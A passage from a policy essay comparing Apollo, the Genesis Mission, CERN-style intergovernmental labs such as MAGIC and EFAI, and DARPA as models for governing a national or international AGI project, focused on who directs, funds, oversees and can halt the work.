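Apollo's record of spreading technology is also mixed. Each of its guidance computers used about 5,000 chips, and that demand helped cut the price per chip from about $1,000 to about $20, according to an essay in Communications of the ACM. The same essay argues that a quarter of Apollo's money would have done more for technology if the National Science Foundation had spent it. Chessen and Martell can fairly reply that they would fund the spread of AI directly instead of hoping for spin-offs.

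### How civilian was Apollo?

Critics of the Apollo model can point out that Apollo was part of the Cold War. American politicians accepted its price because the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline then led to fatal compromises. After the Apollo 1 fire, the flight controller Gene Kranz told his team that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule, and that none of them had stood up and said "Dammit, stop!"

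The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon without fighting each other. Communications of the ACM likens the contest to medieval jousting, a harmless substitute for battle. The Soviet Union lost prestige by coming second, but nobody there had reason to fear that astronauts on the Moon could overthrow the government. A rival might well fear that a superintelligence could. So Apollo is good evidence that a civilian agency can compete hard and in the open, but weak evidence that calling a program peaceful will reassure a rival.

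A second reason for doubt is that Phillips, Apollo's program director, was a serving Air Force general. The Space Act allowed the military to lend officers to NASA with the president's approval. But Phillips worked for civilians. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, had asked him to review North American, and Webb was above them both. Civilian control did not make NASA candid, however. The review was the frankest account of the program that anyone had written, and both Phillips and civilian officials failed to show it to Congress.

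A harder objection to answer is that NASA could be open partly because the most sensitive work happened in a secret military space program alongside it. The law that created NASA left defense work to the Defense Department and called for NASA and the defense agencies to share discoveries that the other could use. The National Reconnaissance Office, which has run American spy satellites since 1961, stayed officially secret until 1992.

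Defenders of the model can reply that separating the civilian and military space programs worked. Apollo remained public, with its Moon missions shown on television, even though the satellite program was secret. But the two programs built different machines, and a lunar lander was no use for photographing Soviet airfields. The same AGI weights could be used to design medicines in a civilian agency and plan cyberattacks in a military one, and an official could copy them from one to the other in an afternoon. A defense exception like the one in the Space Act could therefore give the military everything an AGI project produced, while the civilian agency continued to hold open hearings about the nonmilitary uses.

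### A goal without a finish line

Apollo had an unusually clear goal, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970. NASA worked backward from that date to set deadlines for thousands of subsystems, which was possible because the program needed no scientific breakthroughs. NASA spent heavily on extending known technology, and when it had two workable options it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. Once the Soviet Union had lost the race, political support faded and the government ended the program early. Communications of the ACM contrasts Apollo with ARPANET, the government-funded computer network that preceded the internet, which had no fixed end point and kept changing to suit its users. ARPANET received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding.

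AI resembles ARPANET more than Apollo in this respect. No one can name the day a country finishes spreading AI through its economy, so Congress would find it hard to judge whether a program with that goal was late. Chessen and Martell partly address this problem by asking for specific applications with measurable benefits, and Congress could set a deadline for each. Overseeing a series of smaller programs would be less exciting than a moonshot, but it is feasible.

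AGI itself could serve as the program's endpoint if officials agreed on a test for it. That would help with the schedule but make it more urgent to settle who would control the AGI. NASA had completed its task when the astronauts came home, but the people who built an AGI would have to decide at once who could use it and for what. If Congress designed the program only to reach its goal, as it did with Apollo, there would be no rules for the period after AGI was built, which would matter most.

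### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. On the same day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the mission the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

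Genesis is closer in form to Apollo. The Department of Energy, a civilian department, carries it out. Kratsios provides general leadership, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is in charge of the work. But the department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and some of the participating laboratories belong to its weapons branch, so it is not a purely civilian agency.

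In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*). The department had offered $293 million for this round. At the same time, the White House announced more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). That is about a twentieth of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell estimate would match a single year of Apollo today.

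Genesis differs from an AGI project mainly in its purpose, which is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Officials are building a shared platform of supercomputers, federal data and AI agents, along with models specialized for particular sciences. For general-purpose AI, the researchers use models that companies supply, and the Department of Energy listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its collaborators at the launch. Those companies still decide what to train and release. By October 2026 the total had reached 297 projects, and the department had begun to speak of "Super Intelligence" for science in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents Genesis as the flagship science program in a national race for superintelligence, but the government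 still does not control a frontier model.

Genesis is most useful as a test of the civilian model because of what it lacks. Unlike NASA, which had a statute from the beginning, it rests on an order that a later president could revoke. Gil said in June that Congress needed to appropriate more money for science and write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The order requires an annual report to the president but none to Congress.

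Congress has asked questions anyway. Gil testified to the House Science Committee within weeks of the launch (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July lawmakers pressed Kratsios about research cuts, and he acknowledged that federal science funding would fall overall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has since denied, in an interview, reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). That dispute would be easier to settle if Genesis had a single budget, as Apollo did. Because its money comes from more than 15 agencies, outsiders have a hard time telling new funds from old ones under a new name.

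It is also unclear who will choose the mission's later goals, as CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* noted. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that competition with China already sets the mission's priorities more than the needs of science do. The same was true of Apollo, whose deadline often took precedence over research.

### The five questions

| | Apollo | Chessen and Martell | Genesis Mission |
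|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | The president, through a Senate-confirmed civilian administrator | No answer | The president, through his science adviser and the energy secretary |
| Who pays? | Congress, in open yearly appropriations | The federal government, with no budget set | Congress, through the budgets of more than 15 agencies |
| Who is told? | Congress and the public, with serious gaps | The public, in principle | The president, in a yearly report; Congress, when it holds hearings |
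| Who can refuse or stop the work? | The president; Congress, by withholding money; NASA's own managers | No answer | The president; Congress, by withholding money |
| Who answers for it afterwards? | NASA officials and contractors, in public hearings | No answer | Energy Department and White House officials, to the president and in hearings |

The ambiguous safety test that Aschenbrenner describes would be handled better under Apollo's rules than by a general running a secret program. People with doubts could go to a separate safety office, and a senator could learn of the problem from a reporter. But Senator Mondale didn't hear about the Phillips report for 14 months, and a training run could finish in much less time.

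After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA also promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were completely satisfied with the spacecraft, so the people who would bear the risk could refuse it. In an AGI project, most of the people at risk would be members of the public, and neither Chessen and Martell's plan nor the Genesis order gives anyone the power to refuse on their behalf.

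## The case for an intergovernmental laboratory on the model of CERN

Apollo and the Manhattan Project each answered to a single government. An AGI project on either model would give people in other countries no formal say over a system that could affect them as much as Americans. States set up an intergovernmental laboratory by treaty, and they own, fund and govern it together. Such a laboratory would give at least some of those other countries a vote, and it would let states that cannot afford frontier AI alone share the cost. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but several proposals that use its name would work quite differently.

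### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, eight years after a war in which several of them had fought each other. No single state could easily afford an accelerator to match the American ones. Membership reached 25 when Slovenia joined in 2025.

Under Article II of its convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Groves, by contrast, compartmentalized information within the Manhattan Project.

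The member states govern CERN through a Council, which sets policy, approves research programs and adopts the budget. Each state has one vote and may send two delegates, normally one to represent its government and one to represent its scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, but in practice the Council tries to get close to unanimity. Contributions are based on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and the smallest members pay well under 1 percent.

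The Council appoints a Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all members and can dismiss them by the same majority. The Director-General runs the laboratory, and the convention forbids both the Director-General and the staff from taking instructions from any government. But the Director-General does not command most of the scientists. The two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, each involve roughly 3,000 researchers, most of whom work for universities and institutes around the world. The two collaborations elect their own leaders and raise much of their own money.

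A state's influence at CERN can exceed its one vote. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine. Germany and Britain held out because they wanted the host states, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The other members had enough votes to proceed but did not want to override two of their largest contributors. The members approved the collider that December, after the hosts offered more.

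A state can also leave. Austria's science minister announced in 2009 that the country would withdraw to save its contribution, about 2 percent of CERN's budget. CERN would have carried on without Austria, but the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

People outside the member governments have much less power over CERN. Before the collider started in 2008, some critics feared that it would create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the danger. They concluded that the collider was safe, mainly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. A committee of outside scientists that advises the Council then endorsed their report. The physics was sound, but CERN had largely chosen who would assess the collider's safety, as NASA chose who would investigate the Apollo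 1 fire.

Two critics also sued over the collider in Hawaii. The judge dismissed the case, partly because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost, too little to make the project a major federal action under American environmental law. CERN has legal immunity in its host states, as international organizations usually do. Citizens would find it hard to sue an AGI laboratory with the same status, even in the country that housed its computers.

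### The break with Russia

CERN's members used their power most visibly against Russia, which had never been a member but had observer status and a cooperation agreement. In March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new joint work. In June it announced that it intended to let the cooperation agreement lapse, and it confirmed this at the end of 2023. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN, while others kept it by moving to institutes in other countries.

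Ukraine objected, but the members kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that Russia largely funds. Researchers on the large experiments held back papers from journals for about a year because they could not agree on how to credit Russian institutes, though they kept posting the results online.

The episode is good evidence that an intergovernmental laboratory can act against a major power. But the Council had an easier task than an AGI laboratory would have. Russia had no vote, and the Council could safely wait more than two years for the agreement to expire because CERN publishes its physics anyway. If a state had a copy of an AGI's model weights, ending its membership would not get them back. Expelling a member would also be harder than dropping a partner. CERN's convention allows expulsion only if the state has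 failed to meet its essential obligations and two-thirds of all members vote for it.

### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used it in February 2025 to describe very large computing centers that European companies and scientists would share. Such a center need not build any AI of its own. Three other proposals would have a joint body build advanced AI.

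The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposed a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its average annual spending would be several times CERN's. The laboratory would be an EU Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create by regulation to run research with states and companies. One such body already buys and operates Europe's public supercomputers. Countries outside the EU could also join, because membership would have tiers with different rights.

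As a Joint Undertaking, CFG's laboratory would face more outside scrutiny than CERN does, at least over its spending. CERN answers only to its member states. EU auditors examine Joint Undertakings every year, and the European Parliament votes on whether to approve how each has spent its budget.

CFG is also less strict than CERN about openness and military use. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a later piece on a Franco-German plan for a laboratory, recommends in-house research on sensitive subjects, including work with both civilian and military uses. It lists more reliable defense systems among the benefits and warns that spies will target the laboratory. These are sensible precautions for a laboratory that might produce dangerous AI, but CERN's convention forbids work for military needs and requires CERN to make its results available.

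Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until he left in October 2024, described his version of a CERN for AI that December in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI safely, securely and in the interest of the whole world.

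Brundage's version differs from CFG's plan mainly in that it would include the leading companies. If they worked together, a company that found a safety problem could stop to fix it without falling behind the others. Under CFG's plan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing, with a European competitor behind them. But in Brundage's version the companies that are ahead would have to give up the most, because they would share their best methods with weaker rivals. The United States would also have to share those methods with other countries. Neither seems likely unless a serious accident or a law forces it.

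Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most drastic version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from doing so, though companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The consortium would focus on safety, work under heavy security and share the benefits among its members.

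The case for MAGIC is strong if one accepts Tegmark's fear that the winner of an AGI race would lose control of the machine. The other plans all leave developers with competitors to race against. A sole developer could spend years on a safety problem and would have no commercial reason to release a model early.

MAGIC would be jointly owned, like CERN, but the two have little else in common. CERN has to publish what it learns, whereas MAGIC would have to keep its most important methods secret, because a published method could help someone break the ban. CERN has also never had the right to stop others from doing physics. Fermilab, an American laboratory, ran a rival collider until 2011, and anyone with the money could have built another. MAGIC is closer to the Manhattan Project in its secrecy and concentration, though a group of states would be in charge instead of the president.

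The ban would also need constant enforcement. Governments would probably have to limit the computing power anyone else could use to train a model, and they would have to lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis acknowledge that they do not address whether the ban is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it. This is a large gap, because without an effective ban MAGIC would be one more laboratory competing to build AGI.

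### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris to build a joint laboratory, though on a much smaller scale than CFG had proposed. The official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory that would take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, which calls it the European Future AI Lab, reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

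The laboratory will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The governments plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on public computers' GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, for five years. That would keep about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At a rental price of €2 an hour, this time would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over the whole period, so the public contribution could exceed the private one.

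This is a substantial research budget but a small one for frontier AI. CFG's laboratory would have cost at least 30 times EFAI's starting sum, over a shorter period. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, from 2027, only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI would have to spend most of its money on one model to keep up, which its founders do not seem to intend. They talk of going "beyond large language models", the technology behind today's chatbots, and of helping to create new European companies. EFAI is not yet an AGI project, though it could still matter if it found a better approach.

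EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, the Franco-German plan that CFG was commenting on. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed that plan's early priorities as agentic AI, reinforcement learning, physical AI such as robots, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The plan was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, which is a long delay in AI development.

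It is still unclear who will control the laboratory. The governments intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for digital projects run jointly by several member states. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2025) lists an alliance for language technologies among the existing EDICs. Under EU law, an assembly of members has the final say in an EDIC, adopts its budget and appoints its director. Companies can join if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about work funded by central EU programs.

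If the assembly governs the laboratory itself, the seven governments will be in charge, even if companies supply most of the money. But the EDIC might only manage the public computing time, while a separate non-profit board directs the research. The companies that paid for it could then have much more influence, and EFAI would resemble a privately funded institute with public computers rather than CERN.

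Each state's exact commitment also remains to be fixed, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. Advisers' warnings can have little effect if they have no vote, as the Chicago physicists found in 1945.

CFG urged the founders of the earlier plan not to govern by consensus, which it blames for the troubles of past European ventures. It wanted boards that mix technical experts with politicians, and a director skilled in both science and politics. Yet it also cites CERN, with its researchers of more than 100 nationalities, as a model for sharing resources, and CERN's Council seeks consensus whenever it can. Avoiding consensus makes sense if the laboratory has to keep up with companies, but less so when deciding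 whether to release a dangerous model, where it might be worth letting one worried member delay the release.

### Should governments set up inspectors first?

Some critics of a joint laboratory would prefer an international agency that inspects other developers' AI work. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A laboratory like EFAI places no limits on what OpenAI or a Chinese company may build, and it may add another competitor. It also uses up money, ministers' attention and the time of the few people who understand the most advanced models, all of which an inspection agency would need.

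*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a survey of possible institutions by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, identifies a similar risk even for a joint laboratory that works only on safety. Such a laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most capable systems, where their work might do more good.

One reply is that inspectors need a laboratory to do their job well. In 1946, a year after the Franck report called for international control of the bomb, the American Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped write, concluded that inspection alone would fail. Able scientists would not want a job that was only policing others, and inspectors who did no research would not recognize a new route to a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. MAGIC applies nearly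 the same idea to AI.

The first half of their argument applies well to AI. AI methods change faster than nuclear ones did, and someone who has never trained a large model would struggle to tell whether a company was hiding something. But an agency could hire people who have, or run a modest laboratory for testing, without trying to build AGI. The 1946 plan was also never carried out. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the American version let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Governments did eventually agree to inspections, which have been useful but imperfect. The IAEA did not discover Iraq's secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. On this record, inspection is more achievable than a plan like the one proposed in 1946.

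A laboratory can give states a reason to accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. A country that gave up building its own AGI would want something similar. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a combination like this in 2025. An international agency would check national rules on frontier AI, and states that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would then train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

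Some laboratories would distract from inspection more than others. EFAI probably takes little away from it, since most of its money comes from companies that would not have paid for inspectors. MAGIC or Brundage's project would need years of negotiation among the same heads of government who would have to agree on inspections. MAGIC also could not enforce its ban without inspectors, so its supporters have good reason to want the inspection agency first. In either case, the laboratory and the inspection agency should be separate. An inspection agency trying to build AGI itself would have an interest in finding fault with its competitors, and they would have good reason to keep it out.

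### Was physics an easy case?

A second objection is that CERN works because little money or military power depends on its results, so states have little reason not to share them all. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, did not take a market from any company or give any army a weapon.

CERN's founders chose a subject that would be easy to share. Some early plans included nuclear reactors, which had obvious industrial and military uses, but the founders dropped them and kept to accelerators. This also made it easier to bring in West Germany so soon after the war. CERN later produced something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, and put the software in the public domain in 1993. A laboratory whose members had each paid billions to get ahead in AI would be very unlikely to give away its best model.

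Defenders of such a laboratory can cite the European Coal and Steel Community as evidence that high military stakes can be a reason to share control. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries, which had armed both sides in two world wars, under a joint authority that could bind their governments and companies. They hoped to make another war between them impossible. But the six countries were becoming allies under American protection and already knew how to make steel, whereas the United States and China are rivals that may each hope to get to AGI first.

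ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is a closer comparison because its members include rivals. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it together, even though fusion power could be very lucrative. Russia has stayed a member throughout the war in Ukraine. Sharing the work has slowed the project. Members supply much of the reactor as finished parts so that each country's industry learns the technology, and parts from different countries have to fit together. ITER was supposed to start up around 2016, and its 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034. States seem able to share a valuable technology when it is decades from the market, but AI is already on sale.

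A more modest joint laboratory could follow CERN's founders and leave out the work that states will not share. It could study how models work inside and how to test and control them, and publish nearly all of its research. EFAI has moved partly in this direction by choosing long-term research and open science. Of the possible versions, a laboratory of this kind probably has the best chance of working as CERN does. However, it would leave others to build AGI, so it would give member states no vote on whether to train or release AGI systems.

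### The five questions

Each of these bodies would handle Aschenbrenner's dilemma over a three-month safety delay differently. At a laboratory with CERN's rules, the Director-General could order the delay alone. If the Director-General refused, a worried scientist could go to the delegates of any member state, which is far more recourse than Szilard had. But CERN's Council normally meets about four times a year, so the delegates might not vote until the three months were over. MAGIC could easily accept the delay, as long as its ban had held and it had no rival.

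| | CERN | CFG's European laboratory | MAGIC | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | The member states' Council, through a Director-General | The governing board of an EU Joint Undertaking | The signatory states together | Unclear; member states, if the EDIC runs the laboratory |
| Who pays? | Member states, according to national income | The EU and its partners, €30–35 billion over three years | The signatory states | Companies, mostly in cash; states, in computing time |
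| Who is told? | Everyone, through publication | Members, with limits on sensitive work | The signatory states, under heavy security | The public, in principle, through open science |
| Who can refuse or stop the work? | The Council; a single state can only leave | The board; the EU, by withholding money | The signatory states, which would also stop everyone else | Unclear; funders, by withholding money or computing time |
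| Who answers for it afterwards? | The Director-General, to the Council | The laboratory's managers, to EU auditors and the European Parliament | The consortium, to the signatory states | Unclear |

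## The case for a defense research agency on the model of DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to attempt projects that may well fail, drops the failures, and passes the rest to other organizations. Unlike CERN, it has no laboratory, and unlike Apollo, it does not work toward a single goal. A defense research agency of this kind could spread AGI research across many universities and companies, so that no general or director controlled all of it. This is a promising way to look for methods of controlling advanced AI, but it does not settle who would command an AGI once a team had built one.

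### How DARPA works

The US defense secretary created the agency in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. NASA took over most of its space work the same year. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham) describes an unusually flat organization, in which about 100 program managers report to the heads of a few technical offices, who report to the director. Most program managers come from universities, companies or other laboratories and leave after three to five years.

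A manager proposes a program, typically worth tens of millions of dollars, and has to persuade the office head and the director to fund it. They ask what the program is trying to do, in words without jargon, what it will cost, and what "exams" will show midway whether it is working. George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, first wrote these questions down. The manager then invites bids and often hires several teams to try different methods.

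DARPA program managers may ask outside experts to review bids but do not have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds basic research, requires outside review. If a DARPA team misses its milestones, the manager can end the project with the director's agreement and spend the money elsewhere. Companies did 62 percent of DARPA's research by value in 2020, and universities did 18 percent.

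DARPA has explained that it owns no laboratories because it does not want an institution to protect, and that new managers are free to undo their predecessors' work. This is an advantage because people who run a laboratory with thousands of staff and a half-built machine find it much harder to admit that an idea has failed.

DARPA's director answers to the defense secretary through the under secretary for research and engineering and that official's deputy, both civilians. Congress approves the agency's budget, which was $4.3 billion in 2026. Congress also required DARPA to submit a strategic plan every two years until it repealed that rule in 2015.

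A program can go badly wrong when so few people check each decision. In the 1960s the agency ran Project AGILE, a classified program to support American forces in Vietnam and elsewhere. William Godel, the deputy director who had proposed it, treated it as his own covert operation, and the agency's directors knew little about what he did. The work included defoliants such as Agent Orange. The program ran for about a decade until a new director, who thought it an embarrassment, closed it.

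### From an idea to Siri

The Personalized Assistant that Learns, a DARPA AI program from the 2000s, went through every stage from idea to handover, although it was larger and more centrally planned than most DARPA programs. Bonvillian and colleagues trace it to Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, who wanted computers that could learn from experience. Tether hired Ron Brachman to run the office responsible for the program. Brachman was a leading AI researcher at AT&T, which was cutting its research.

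Brachman consulted other researchers and held a workshop. They settled on a virtual assistant that could find information and schedule meetings. DARPA published a call for proposals, and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, submitted a 20-page plan to combine speech, vision, planning and other parts of AI. Tether rejected it and told the team to concentrate on learning. SRI revised the plan and won the larger of two contracts, and Carnegie Mellon University won the smaller. DARPA brought in a program manager, David Gunning, only after the proposals had arrived.

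SRI's contract had four phases, each ending with a test. The researchers plotted the system's performance with and without learning, so anyone could see whether the learning helped. Members of Congress noticed the program's size and threatened to cancel it, but Brachman and others defended it successfully.

The last phase was for handing the results over. The military put some of the software into Command Post of the Future, a system for commanders. SRI used the technology to develop Siri and set up a company to sell it, and Apple later bought the company. A version for DARPA's own managers never got through the agency's computer certification. The public had paid for the research, but Apple's executives decided what Siri would do, and military officers decided how to use the software in Command Post of the Future.

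### ARPANET's passage to civilian hands

DARPA's most famous program began as a way to connect research computers. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, had three terminals, one for each of three distant computers that could not communicate with each other. He asked the director for money to link such machines and got about $1 million after a short conversation. A Massachusetts company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, won the contract to build the switching equipment. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) dates the first signal, from the University of California in Los Angeles to the Stanford Research Institute (later SRI), to 29 October 1969. The network had four nodes and split messages into packets that could take different routes, so that one broken node would not disable the whole network.

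DARPA did not want to run a working network forever, so it offered ARPANET to AT&T in the early 1970s. AT&T declined, and in 1975 the Defense Communications Agency took over the network. In 1983 the military moved its own traffic to a separate network and left ARPANET to researchers. The National Science Foundation then built a faster network for universities. DARPA shut ARPANET down in 1990, and in 1995 the NSF handed its own traffic to commercial carriers.

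This is the best evidence that defense money need not mean permanent military control. But the military ran the network first, civilians took more than 20 years to take it over, and nobody had planned the handover at the start. The armed forces also lost very little by sharing, because they kept their own network and were no worse off when a university used the same protocols (the rules computers use to exchange data). By contrast, officers who thought an AGI would decide the next war would have a strong reason not to share it.

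### An earlier attempt at machine intelligence

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Japan had just announced its own large program, the Fifth Generation computer project, which helped persuade Congress to fund the initiative. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

The planners pictured the program as a pyramid, with faster chips and new computer designs at the bottom supporting software for vision, speech and expert reasoning, which would support three military applications at the top. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. Robert Kahn, who led the computing office, mainly wanted to build up the lower levels, while Robert Cooper, the director, wanted applications he could show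 to Congress and the armed services.

The vehicle drove along a test road at walking pace in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometers an hour two years later, but shadows and changes in the light interfered with its cameras. DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. Jack Schwartz, the new head of the computing office, thought much of the AI work was premature and cut it sharply in the late 1980s. By the early 1990s the money was going mainly to powerful parallel computers.

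In their 2002 book on the program, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that it had produced real technical successes but never machine intelligence, and that its managers never worked out how to coordinate so many separate projects. The successes included better speech recognition and robot vans at Carnegie Mellon, where a small neural network learned to steer in 1989. Today's AI descends partly from that kind of neural network research, which was a minor part of the plan.

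Strategic Computing's failure counts against the hope that an agency could build AGI by funding all the pieces and fitting them together, though defenders of the model can fairly argue that the program failed mostly because computers were far too slow, and that no other institution would have done better. The program also shows a weakness in how DARPA supports a field. Bonvillian and colleagues found that its AI money has come in waves lasting perhaps five years, and that research groups can suffer badly when a wave ends. DARPA's method suits a search for new ideas better than safety research that has to keep up with each new model.

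### Congress ends a surveillance program

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA began a program called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to search very large collections of records, possibly including purchases, travel and medical data, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser, ran the office in charge of it. A jury had convicted him over the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, but an appeals court had overturned the verdict.

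The program was not classified, and DARPA described it on its own website. Newspapers began covering it in November 2002, and civil liberties groups and members of both parties soon objected to it as a threat to Americans' privacy. In February 2003 Congress limited spending on the program and said DARPA should consult lawmakers before developing such tools for use against people in the United States. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness that May. In July two senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning a market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations. He resigned in August, and in September Congress ended the program's funding and closed his office.

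Congress stopped a DARPA program within about ten months of the first big news stories. During the bomb project, Representative Engel had asked for much less and got almost nothing. Under the same loose supervision, DARPA kept the classified Project AGILE going for about a decade, probably because it received less publicity.

But the September law let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, under terms set out in a classified annex. National Journal reported in 2006 that several projects had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency. Congress had closed the DARPA office publicly, but people outside the intelligence committees had little means of tracking where the software went.

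### Who has proposed this for AGI?

Very few people have proposed a DARPA for building AGI, and nobody has developed the idea as fully as Aschenbrenner did his government project or Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did MAGIC. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) comes closest. It proposes that democratic governments lead AGI development, with ARPANET, Apollo and the Manhattan Project as models. On the ARPANET model, a network of institutions would each try their own approach and share results through open standards. A new national agency would lead the work, which could be funded by a tax on technology companies.

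Leader proposes combining this with the Manhattan Project's central command. The two conflict when a team wants to publish something that the agency's head wants to keep secret, and the proposal does not specify who would decide.

Salon's *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, an essay by a sociologist, lists DARPA among several inspirations. Despite the essay's title, the project it proposes could consist of grants to university laboratories or of prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete method of keeping AI's goals in line with people's. The essay limits the project to safety research, on the grounds that a broader one would advance dangerous capabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a similar idea, asking DARPA to lead a program on understanding, controlling and securing AI systems.

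These proposals have good reason to borrow from DARPA. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so it makes sense to pay several teams to try different methods and stop funding the ones that fail. A program manager can also act on a new result within weeks, without waiting for a council of member states to meet. And a public agency can fund safety research that companies have little reason to support, because it would help their competitors as much as themselves or give them grounds to delay a product.

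The case for using DARPA to build AGI itself is much weaker. DARPA's 2026 budget would cover less than a twentieth of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell thought a single training run might cost by 2027. A manager could not pay for one such run, let alone for three competing teams. In an earlier campaign, AI Next, DARPA spread a little over $2 billion across some 50 programs, or about $40 million each. That is a sensible way to fund research, but it would leave each program with too little money to build a frontier model.

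### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026 DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge, a program called for in the Action Plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, works with them. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, five of them about interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does). The others concern control (making AI reliably do what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. Officials drew up the list after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They plan to revise it every six months.

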